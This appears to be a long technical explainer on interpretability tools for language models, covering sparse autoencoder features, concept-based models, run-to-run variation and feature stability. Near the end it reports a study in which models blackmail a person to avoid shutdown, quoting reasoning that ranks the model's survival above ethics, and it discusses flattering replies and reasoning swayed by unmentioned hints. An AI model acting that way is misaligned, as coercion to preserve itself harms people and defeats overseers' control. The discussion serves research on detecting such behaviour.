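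The lack of a detected change in reliance is also weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. A study of 26 people could miss a moderate effect, and the measure counts every edit equally. Someone who corrects one false number gets a higher reliance score than someone who rewrites ten sound sentences, even though the first person relies on the draft less blindly. A study could put known errors in the drafts, then count how many of those errors people corrected and how many correct statements they made wrong. This would show whether their caution improved their work.

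## Can a state spread across the network be tied to one word or label?

A concept usually spans many numbers in a column, and each of those numbers also helps represent other concepts. Attention copies and combines information between columns, so the model may hold a concept several words after the word that introduced it. A designer who puts one label on one word therefore has to make two unsafe assumptions, that the model keeps the concept in one identifiable place and that this place is in the column above that word.

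### Three concepts in two numbers

*Superposition* means that a network stores more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving them directions that overlap. With only two numbers, two directions can be at right angles, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them. The most even arrangement puts the three 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cats} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{law} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{music} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

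The first number changes with all three concepts, and "law" affects both numbers, so neither number can have its own label. Projecting the activation onto the concepts' directions works better. If a text concerns only cats, with strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. Its dot product is 2 with "cats" and −1 with each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct reading of 2 for "cats" and 0 for the others.

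If the text concerns cats and law, each with strength 2, the two vectors add to $(1, 1.73)$. The readouts for "cats" and "law" are then both 1, half the true strength, because each direction points partly against the other. A display with a threshold of 1.5 would mark neither. If all three concepts have strength 2, the vectors cancel to $(0, 0)$, and no readout could distinguish this text from one that concerns none of them.

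A model can tolerate this *interference* because any one word involves very few of the concepts it can represent. But interference can produce false marks. In a larger space, the directions for two concepts might have a dot product of 0.3. If the first concept had a strength of 5, it would add 1.5 to the reading for the second, even if the second were absent.

### A concept held at the full stop

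An attention head adds to each position a weighted sum of what it reads there and at earlier positions:

$$\text{added to } h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, M x_j$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. The head's matrix $M$ can turn one direction into another, so the head may read "nuts" and write something more abstract.

Suppose a model processes the sentence "Tom can't eat nuts." and a feature in the layer above the head is labelled "dietary restriction". The columns above "can't" and "nuts" hold only the meanings of those words, along directions other than the feature's, and the head combines them at the full stop. This example is invented.

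| Token | Attention from the full stop | Written towards "dietary restriction" per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| can't | 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 |
| eat | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| nuts | 0.50 | 6 | 3.0 |
| . | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The feature activates at 4.3 on the full stop and 0 everywhere else, so the overlay shades the full stop and leaves "nuts" blank. The mark is accurate, because the model does represent the concept there. But a reader who took the full stop as the source of the concept would edit the wrong character. Without the full stop, the model could combine the same words at the next token. An attribution score would point to "nuts" and "can't", but it wouldn't identify the concept they produced together.

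In real models, Lindsey and colleagues found the planned word "rabbit" represented at a line break, and Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" in two columns, only one of which had much effect on the answer. Word order also matters, because an ordinary model reading "the bank of the river" can settle on the riverside meaning of "bank" only once it reaches "river".

### What an SAE repairs and what it leaves

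An SAE addresses the overlap within a column. In the example with cats, law and music, a dictionary of three entries gives each concept its own entry, although the activation has only two numbers. Some interference remains. If the encoder and decoder use the three directions unchanged, the text about cats and law gives readings of 1 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds $(0.5, 0.87)$, which is only half of the original vector, $(1, 1.73)$. A real SAE also leaves some activation that no feature reconstructs, and this remainder has no label even if it strongly affects the output. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs, error nodes accounted for 39% of the influence on the output.

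As a dictionary grows, features also split. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra, geometry and calculus. The marks become more specific, but a reader who follows only one of these features misses some of the mathematics in a text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested how SAEs and similar methods separate known concepts. Each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was distributed across many features. For one label in a display to stand for one concept, the labelled feature must represent only that concept, and no other feature can represent it. SAEs come much closer to meeting the first condition than the second.

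A more misleading problem is *absorption*, in which a general feature stays silent because a specific one has taken over its work. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a mathematics feature that fails to activate when an algebra feature does. The cause is the penalty on activity in the SAE's training. Suppose a text about algebra has the activation $(1, 1)$, where the first number stands for mathematics and the second for what is particular to algebra. With directions of length 1, as is usual, the SAE can rebuild this activation exactly in two ways:

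$$1 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.41 \times (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

The version on the left uses a mathematics feature and an algebra feature, with a total strength of 2. The version on the right uses only an algebra feature that has mathematics built into its direction, with a total strength of 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the version on the right. The mathematics feature still activates on geometry, and every example on its dashboard fits its label, so the dashboard doesn't show that it misses algebra. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues' main Arabic feature did not activate on a prefix that a different Arabic feature covered.

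### Testing features on new texts

Tian and colleagues measured a feature's *sensitivity*, the probability that it activates on a text similar to those that already activate it. They searched 2 million tokens for places where the feature was active and cut out snippets with ten tokens on either side. They gave 15 of these snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts with the same property. For a feature active on "watermelon", for example, it would write new sentences about watermelons. They estimated sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated the feature.

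Their most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 10,000 features and tested 2,061. They excluded features with too few examples. They also excluded features that often stopped activating when their own examples were shortened, since these might need more context than a snippet provides. Most of the tested features had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1.

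A good label did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 tested features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The problem is therefore uncommon but serious where it occurs. Across all tested features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

The researchers checked whether the scores were low because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. They mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate a well-labelled feature with genuine examples and unrelated texts. Annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, compared each text with the feature's examples without knowing which group it came from. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones and one of the 62 unrelated texts. The imitations were therefore good, and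 most of the failures came from the features.

The problem is probably larger for someone reading an overlay than these figures suggest. GPT-4.1-mini wrote new texts by imitating a feature's examples and never saw its label. In early trials, adding a written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general. A reader sees only the label, so they will expect marks in places that the examples would have ruled out. The study also excluded almost four in five of the features in its largest SAE, including all the rare ones, and a safety reviewer may most want to follow a rare feature.

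Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Tian and colleagues found the same trend across seven SAE designs, including one meant to avoid the problems that come with size. Splitting and absorption would both produce this trend, though the study didn't measure how much each contributed. Sensitivity was higher in SAEs that allowed more features to be active on each token, so a designer can reduce missing marks by accepting a more crowded display.

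### What an unmarked word means

Suppose half of the passages in a set of replies flatter the user, and a "flattery" feature activates on half of those passages (a sensitivity of 0.5) and on no others. Out of 100 passages, it would mark 25 and leave 75 blank, and 25 of the blank ones would contain flattery. A reader who assumed the blank passages were free of flattery would be wrong about a third of them.

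The concept may also be in the text but not in the model's activation. The annotators judged whether texts looked alike to people, and the model may process two such texts differently. In that case the feature should be inactive, and the blank is accurate information about the model. With absorption, the activation contains the general concept but the feature doesn't activate. The overlay is blank in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by training a probe for the concept on the same layer. If the probe detected the concept where the feature was inactive, the activation would contain information that the dictionary had failed to capture.

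An unmarked word therefore doesn't rule out the concept. A legend can explain this, but readers may still take a missing mark as a sign that the concept is absent, especially in a tool for finding problems.

### Showing the remainder or the group

A display can admit that its features are incomplete by showing how much of each activation they fail to rebuild. With $\hat{h}$ as the SAE's reconstruction, the unexplained share is

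$$\frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

For the text about cats and law, the unexplained share is 25%, because the missing part is half as long as the activation and the formula squares the lengths. An interface could put a grey line under words with a high share, to warn the reader not to rely on the blanks there. The line wouldn't show what was missing or whether it affected the output. It would also miss absorption. In the algebra example, the SAE rebuilds the activation exactly, so the unexplained share is zero even though the mathematics feature is inactive.

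Grouping related features deals with that case. If one mark stands for "mathematics, algebra or geometry" and takes its strength from the most active of the three, the algebra text gets marked. Combining features should add few unrelated meanings, given the finding that each feature corresponds to at most one concept. Finding the right features to group is difficult. A public set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B provides 65,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers, about 1.7 million in total.

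*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring these features. The user starts with a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the software retrieves features whose labels are close to them in meaning. To group the retrieved features by direction, it draws balls around selected features until every feature is inside at least one. It then makes each ball a node in a graph and links nodes that share a feature. If a node has more than five features, the software shrinks the balls. In one node, three features concerned music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in the full space, but an ordinary two-dimensional map distorted how close they were.

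The groups can be no more accurate than the labels used to find them. A search for "fox" returned features about Fox News in layer after layer. One node contained sugar, honey and bee because it lay where food and animal features meet. An overlay that shaded this whole node as "animals" would mark a recipe with honey in it. Yan and colleagues' tool shows the groups to researchers on a map. To use them on text, someone would have to check each group's members and decide where the group ends.

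### Checking a label by intervention

If switching off a "flattery" feature makes a reply less flattering, that is better evidence for the label than a list of examples, but confirming the label also requires that other concepts stay unchanged. *From Isolation to Entanglement* steered SAE features and found that changing one feature generally affected many concepts. This happened even when the training data contained every combination of concepts equally often, so it didn't depend on the concepts usually occurring together. A researcher who measured only flattery would count the test as a success and miss a change in, say, formality.

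A negative result can mislead too. On the algebra text, the mathematics feature is already at zero, so switching it off changes nothing. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use mathematics there, even though the algebra feature represents it. Intervening on a whole group of features avoids this mistake, which may partly explain why swapping groups of Texas and California features worked so well in the Dallas experiments.

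Such tests may also be too easy to pass. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs with random components did as well as fully trained ones on standard measures of probing and causal editing. If this result holds, a researcher needs to compare an intervention with the same edit along random directions before treating its effect as evidence for the label.

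### A model built from named concepts

Guide Labs argues that researchers shouldn't have to search for concepts in a finished model, so it trained Steerling-8B in a way that requires the model to use labelled concepts as it learns. In June 2026 the company opened Clarity, a chat interface built on Steerling, to invited users. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) call it the first inherently interpretable AI platform.

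To get labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped similar tags, and merged the groups into 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labelled the passages in the training data. Near its output, Steerling splits the activation into a part built from these named concepts, a part built from concepts that it learned without names, and a residual. The score for a possible next word $y$ splits in the same way:

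$$\text{logit}_y = \sum_i k_i\, (K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\, (U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is its direction. Similarly, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the strength and direction of unnamed concept $j$, $\varepsilon$ is the residual, and $W_y$ is the row of the output table for word $y$. Each concept's contribution is exact because the model computes its output from this sum. Contributions calculated from an SAE's features aren't guaranteed to be exact, since the model doesn't use those features to compute its output.

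The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't follow that the output consists mostly of named concepts. Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 after the second of Steerling's three training stages. To calculate it, the company takes the size of each of the three terms and divides the first two by the total. Suppose the named concepts contribute 1.0 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 7.8 and the residual 1.2. The result is

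$$\frac{1.0 + 7.8}{1.0 + 7.8 + 1.2} = 0.88$$

even though named concepts supplied only a tenth of the score. The published figure can't show how close Steerling is to this invented case. There are about three unnamed concepts for every named one, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them afterwards from the words they promote, much as researchers label SAE features. The company also tried removing the residual, which raises the contribution to 1 by definition, but the model became so much less capable that it put the residual back.

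The sum also covers only the last step. A network of billions of parameters determines which concepts are active, and that network is no easier to read than those in other models. If Steerling named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the sum could show which concepts favoured "Austin", but not whether the model had first identified the state as Texas. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

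A concept's name may not fit even when its contribution to each word is exact. The company describes *concept leakage*, in which a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender, so the label would describe only part of what the variable does. Training discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out. In one test, a language model rated how well each named concept's label matched the words the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. In another, eight people rated labels for 34 concepts. They gave the company's labels 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people 3.50, and labels from similar but different concepts 2.72. The raters compared the labels with words from passages tagged with each concept, so this test shows that the labels make sense to people but not that the model uses the concepts in that sense.

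Clarity lets users test a label by strengthening or suppressing a concept. Plant and Guo asked for a description of a computer scientist and got one that assumed the scientist was a man. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. They take this as a reason to be more confident about using the chatbot in hiring, but one answer is far too little evidence for that. The label also doesn't mention the concept's effect on gender, since a reader would expect it to govern words such as "teacher".

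Guide Labs' broader test gives better evidence. When the model was steered towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, its output scored an average of 1.25 for the presence of the concept and 1.06 for text quality, each out of 2. An earlier version had scored lower on both, and some of its rarer concepts didn't respond to steering at any strength. The company then trained the model to activate a concept when someone injected its direction and to use words associated with that concept. The later scores show that users can control the model through its labels, but they are weaker evidence about what those concepts do when nobody is steering.

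### Labelling a passage instead of a word

Steerling also handles spread across positions differently. Its training labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, usually around 150 tokens long, but not where. To compare the model's guesses with these labels, the training software computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

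One token with $k_t = 0.95$ satisfies the label, and so do 150 tokens with $k_t = 0.02$ each, which together also give about 0.95. Training can therefore spread a concept faintly across a passage, leaving no word that stands out enough to mark. Unlike an ordinary model, Steerling also lets information move in both directions within each block of 64 tokens.

Clarity's display fits this design. With nothing selected, a panel lists the most common concepts in the chat. When the user clicks on a passage, the panel lists the concepts that contributed to it, adding up each concept's contributions over all the passage's tokens. The display therefore doesn't assign a concept to a full stop or any other single token. But the reader can no longer check the label against one word, which was the main advantage of marking the text. Plant and Guo say that links from the output to the relevant parts of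 the input will come later.

Steerling's capability is modest. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged 48.2% to 67.3%, though Guide Labs estimates that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Asking Steerling the same question wouldn't explain a stronger model's answer.

Named concepts can also fail to activate, so blanks remain a problem. Guide Labs measures whether Steerling detects the right concepts with a loss averaged over all 33,732 of them, and reports a value of 0.002. That sounds nearly perfect, but almost every concept is absent from any given passage. If each passage had eight concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $p = 8/33{,}732$, would score

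$$-p \ln p - (1 - p)\ln(1 - p) \approx 0.0022$$

The reported value is therefore weak evidence of how often Steerling misses a concept that is present. Tian and colleagues' method would measure this directly, since it works for any part of a model that responds to text. Researchers could collect passages that activate a named concept, have a language model write similar passages, and count how often the concept fails to activate on the new ones.

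## Would the same readout appear if the model ran again?

A readout on a screen comes from one run. If the user sends the same message again, the reply and its marks and gauges may differ. Readouts can differ between runs because of the random sampling of words, the arithmetic on a busy server, the training of the SAE behind the marks, or small changes in how the user phrases the request. Only some of these change the readout when the text stays the same.

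| What differs | Does the text change? | Does the readout change on the same text? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Often | No |
| Server load | Sometimes | Very slightly |
| Random seed of the SAE's training | No | Often, for SAE features |
| Wording of the prompt | Often | The prompt is no longer the same text |

### One reply among many

If sampling picks a different word on a second run, the model computes everything after that word from a different text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of reasoning is therefore too little evidence to explain what a model does. In one test, they asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. On the eight prompts they chose because the answers varied, the model said yes in 46% of runs on average. An overlay on one run would show the reasoning behind that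 run's decision, but the next run might reach the opposite decision.

The model processes the user's first message before the software samples anything, so TalkTuner's guesses and the trait scores for that message are the same in every run. They can vary from the second message onwards, because the conversation then includes a sampled reply.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan, and the software runs the request five times. In each run, it scores sycophancy at the end of the user's message and again as an average over the reply. The scores in this example are invented.

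| Run | Score before the reply | Average score over the reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | Lists the main risks |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Questions the sales forecast |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Asks who the customers are |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.71 | Calls the plan brilliant |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | Praises the idea, doubts the costs |

A user who got the fourth reply would see a gauge at 71% and might conclude that the chatbot flatters everyone. Users who got the other four replies would see 12 to 22% and have no reason to worry. Each gauge is accurate for its own reply, but none shows that the same request can produce both high and low readings.

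### Different answers at temperature zero

Users can turn sampling off by setting the temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt often still gives different texts. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

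The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With only three significant digits,

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 100 + 0.8 \to 101$$

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. To keep the chip busy, its programs split long sums differently for small and large batches. The number of other users can therefore change the last digits of a logit. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this can change which one ranks higher, and the texts diverge from there. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a typical language model gives identical results when it processes an identical batch, which is evidence against the popular explanation that the differences come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

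The lab wrote replacement programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out the same. These programs made the server slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. A service that also fixes the random seed can repeat a sampled reply, but the user would still see only one of the possible replies.

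Rounding barely changes a trait score because the score adds up thousands of numbers, but it can change which features make a cutoff. If an SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features on each token, a tiny change can swap the 64th and the 65th, so a faint mark may appear in one run and not in another, while the strong ones stay.

### Replaying a fixed text

To find out what the model computed when it called the plan brilliant, the software can feed the prompt and the stored reply through the model as one input, without having it write the reply again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check whether companies run the models they claim to run. The model processes all the tokens in one pass, often handling three to five times as many per second as when it writes them, and it samples nothing because the text already exists. Replaying the fourth reply would give 0.71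 again, so two people who disagree about the reading can at least examine the same numbers. Natural-language descriptions can change between replays because the network that writes them samples its own words.

The replayed readout closely matches the original, but not always exactly. When the model writes, it processes one new token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. During replay, it processes many tokens together, which can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, can vary more because the choice of subnetwork may depend on other requests in the batch.

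Using the wrong copy of the model matters more than rounding. Karvonen and colleagues compared compressed records of the activations and could tell a model stored in 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens, even when allowing for ordinary numerical differences. This doesn't show how much a particular readout would change, but a readout from a compressed copy of the model can't count as a replay of the original, so a useful record needs more than the conversation's visible text.

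| What to store | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every token, including the system prompt and hidden formatting | The same visible text can split into tokens in more than one way |
| Exact model version and numerical precision | Different weights or rounding give different activations |
| Serving software and type of chip | They affect the order of addition |
| Any steering, or text added for the reading | TalkTuner's controls change activations, and its readings come from a hidden sentence |
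| The tool's version, layer, scale and threshold | The same activation can give a different number or no mark |

The temperature and random seed matter for checking that the model wrote the text, though they aren't needed to recompute activations. Karvonen and colleagues explain that someone could write a reply by hand, run it through the model and store the activations, which a replay would then match perfectly. With the original seed, a checker can work out which token the software should have picked at each point. In their tests of honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

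A replay can't show what would have happened if the model had written a different reply, so replaying the fourth reply any number of times won't reveal that the other four were critical. Replaying also requires the model's weights. A user who copies a closed model's reply into an open model gets the open model's readout for that text.

### A second dictionary for the same model

Even with identical activations, the marks can change if the interface uses another SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. The researchers paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted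 a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features look legitimate. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature is active. The most similar feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on characters inside longer words. A reader who saw the first label on a legal text couldn't tell that another training run had produced no matching feature.

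Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and gave each feature in one of them a reappearance rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a matching feature}}{95}$$

The researchers compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The features that seldom reappeared responded more often to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

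A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something real. Suppose one SAE has features along $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has them along

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The two sets span the same space, but no feature has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other set, so all three fail the 0.7 test. On an activation of $(1,0,0)$, the first SAE would mark one feature at full strength and the second would mark two at 0.67. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in real SAEs. The unstable features differed between runs but together covered much the same part of the activation space.

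Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features were less likely to recur in another run than features picked at random. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, and they report a similar result in four other models. In each of the five models, 19 to 27 of 50 randomly picked features would have had no match.

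The cause is a few tokens with enormous activations along a single direction. For example, an SAE might have to rebuild $(1, 0)$. It could use one feature in that direction, or two features along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with strength 0.625, because their second numbers cancel. TopK SAEs, a common type, limit how many features are active but not how strong they are, so training doesn't favor the single feature, and each run ends up with a different combination. Removing one of the pair leaves $(0.5, \pm 0.375)$, and the nonzero second number, which was never in the activation, makes the removed feature look important.

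This result is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared random samples from the stable and unstable groups rather than the top 50. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and recurrence. But an interface that lists the features that this test ranks as most influential in a model would show users some of the least repeatable ones. The problem didn't appear in Gemma-2-2B, which many displays are built on, or in Gemma-2-9B, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred, respectively.

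### Making features recur

In the affected models, between 4 and 39.5% of the top-50 features recurred. Removing the dominant direction before training, and adding it back to the SAE's output, raised that share to between 73 and 99.5%. Delisle and Tan also tried a penalty on the total strength of active features. In the example above, the single feature has a strength of 1 and the pair has a total of 1.25, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

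Other remedies have bigger drawbacks. Features recur very reliably in older SAEs that rely entirely on such a penalty, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that these SAEs rebuild activations less accurately. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised large weights in SAEs for a very small model. Under a strict test, the shared fraction of surviving features rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about nine in ten features died. The researchers suspect that training a smaller dictionary would bring much of the same benefit. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most and briefly trained a new SAE from them, which rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

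Tian and colleagues found that allowing more active features per token reduces missing marks, but it also makes features less likely to recur across training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three training runs on a small Pythia model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features recurred in both other runs, but with 256, only 3% did, partly because most features were rarely or never active.

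Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Their measure averages the similarity of matched features, so it can't be compared directly with the share of features that pass a similarity cutoff. The percentages in these studies also depend on the model, how long training lasts and how strictly features are matched. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting how stable an SAE's features are alongside how well it rebuilds activations.

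### Shorter prompts, larger scores

Trait scores depend on wording, though not on an SAE. While building their 2025 panel, Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter system prompts produced scores further from zero than longer prompts with the same meaning. They also needed complete, properly punctuated sentences to get stable scores. They don't say how large either effect was.

The researchers suspect that longer prompts add noise because more activations are averaged together. But the panel takes its score from the last token alone, so any averaging would have to happen inside the model, through attention, and they didn't test this. Reading only the last token might also explain why punctuation is needed. If the user leaves out the final full stop, the panel reads the activations at a word instead. Participants in the panel's study had to write at least 100 characters in grammatical sentences,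 so their scores were probably steadier than those of people typing freely.

Suppose a designer writes "Be kind and patient with the user" and the panel shows 60% empathy. The designer adds three sentences explaining what kindness means, and the score falls to 45%. It may have fallen because the chatbot will now be colder, or only because the prompt is longer. Comparing several replies to the same questions under both prompts would help show which explanation is right. Rerunning either prompt wouldn't help, because it would give the same score each time.

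The software could instead rewrite the prompt in several ways and show the range of scores. This would take little compute, because the panel computes its score before the model generates a reply. The designer would still have to check that the rewritten prompts mean the same thing.

### Showing more than one value

The obvious way to show variation is an interval around the gauge, but an interval can answer the wrong question. For the five replies about the business plan, the average is 0.276 and the standard deviation is 0.245. The usual 95% interval for the average is

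$$0.276 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.245}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.276 \pm 0.305$$

or about −0.03 to 0.58. It leaves out the flattering reply at 0.71, because it estimates the average over many runs and not the range of single replies. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which five values with one outlier give little reason to believe. Five dots on the gauge would be more informative and easier to read.

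Putting the replies next to their dots would show the user what kind of text gets a high score. It would also help with TalkTuner's controls, where a single shorter holiday plan could be due to the new setting or to sampling. A few samples can still miss rare behaviour. If the model flatters in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that it won't flatter in any of five runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Few chat services would pay for 29 replies to every message, so sampling this many replies suits testing before release better than everyday use.

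In the user studies of TalkTuner and the two trait panels, people saw readings from only one run at a time, so we can't tell from those studies whether a range would help people or just give them more to ignore. Researchers could show one group a single reply with its gauge and another group five replies with five dots, then ask both groups how many of the next 20 replies will flatter the user. They could check the predictions by running the model 20 more times.

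A branching display keeps the text in one piece and opens alternatives where the model was undecided. Splitting at every uncertain token would produce many trivial branches, since the model may hesitate between two wordings of the same fact. Macar and colleagues offer a better rule, which is to split where the choice changes the outcome. For the job candidates, they measured a sentence's effect as

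$$\text{effect} = P(\text{yes after the sentence}) - P(\text{yes before it})$$

and estimated both probabilities by running the model onwards from each point. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed strongly towards "no".

Resampling a model's reasoning can correct a reader's first impression of which sentences matter. In a test where models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, Macar and colleagues resampled until the reasoning contained nothing like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The rate of blackmail hardly changed, even though that sentence looks decisive. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The method used 100 runs per sentence, so a 50-sentence chain of reasoning would need 5,000 runs.

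Some influences on a model's answer have no branching point. In one experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose cases where its reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then added that reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a copy of the question without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, and in those cases a display that marked only large branching points would show nothing.

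For SAE features, the interface could print the reappearance rate beside the label, such as "found in 90 of 95 dictionaries". Few developers will train 96 SAEs for this, but Lim and colleagues could predict recurrence from a single training run. Their classifier ranked a recurring feature above a non-recurring one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its neighbours', and, to the researchers' surprise, features in crowded regions recurred more. The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it did worse than guessing until they rescaled the classifier's inputs, so a developer would have to check it on each new family of models.

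Two features with matching directions may still do different things in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, recommends also testing whether removing each feature changes the output in the same way. A feature that passes both tests should get a more confident mark. One that fails them should still be represented in the display, because it may be one run's way of dividing up information that every run finds. A mark for the whole group of related features would preserve that information without suggesting that the individual label is the only possible one.
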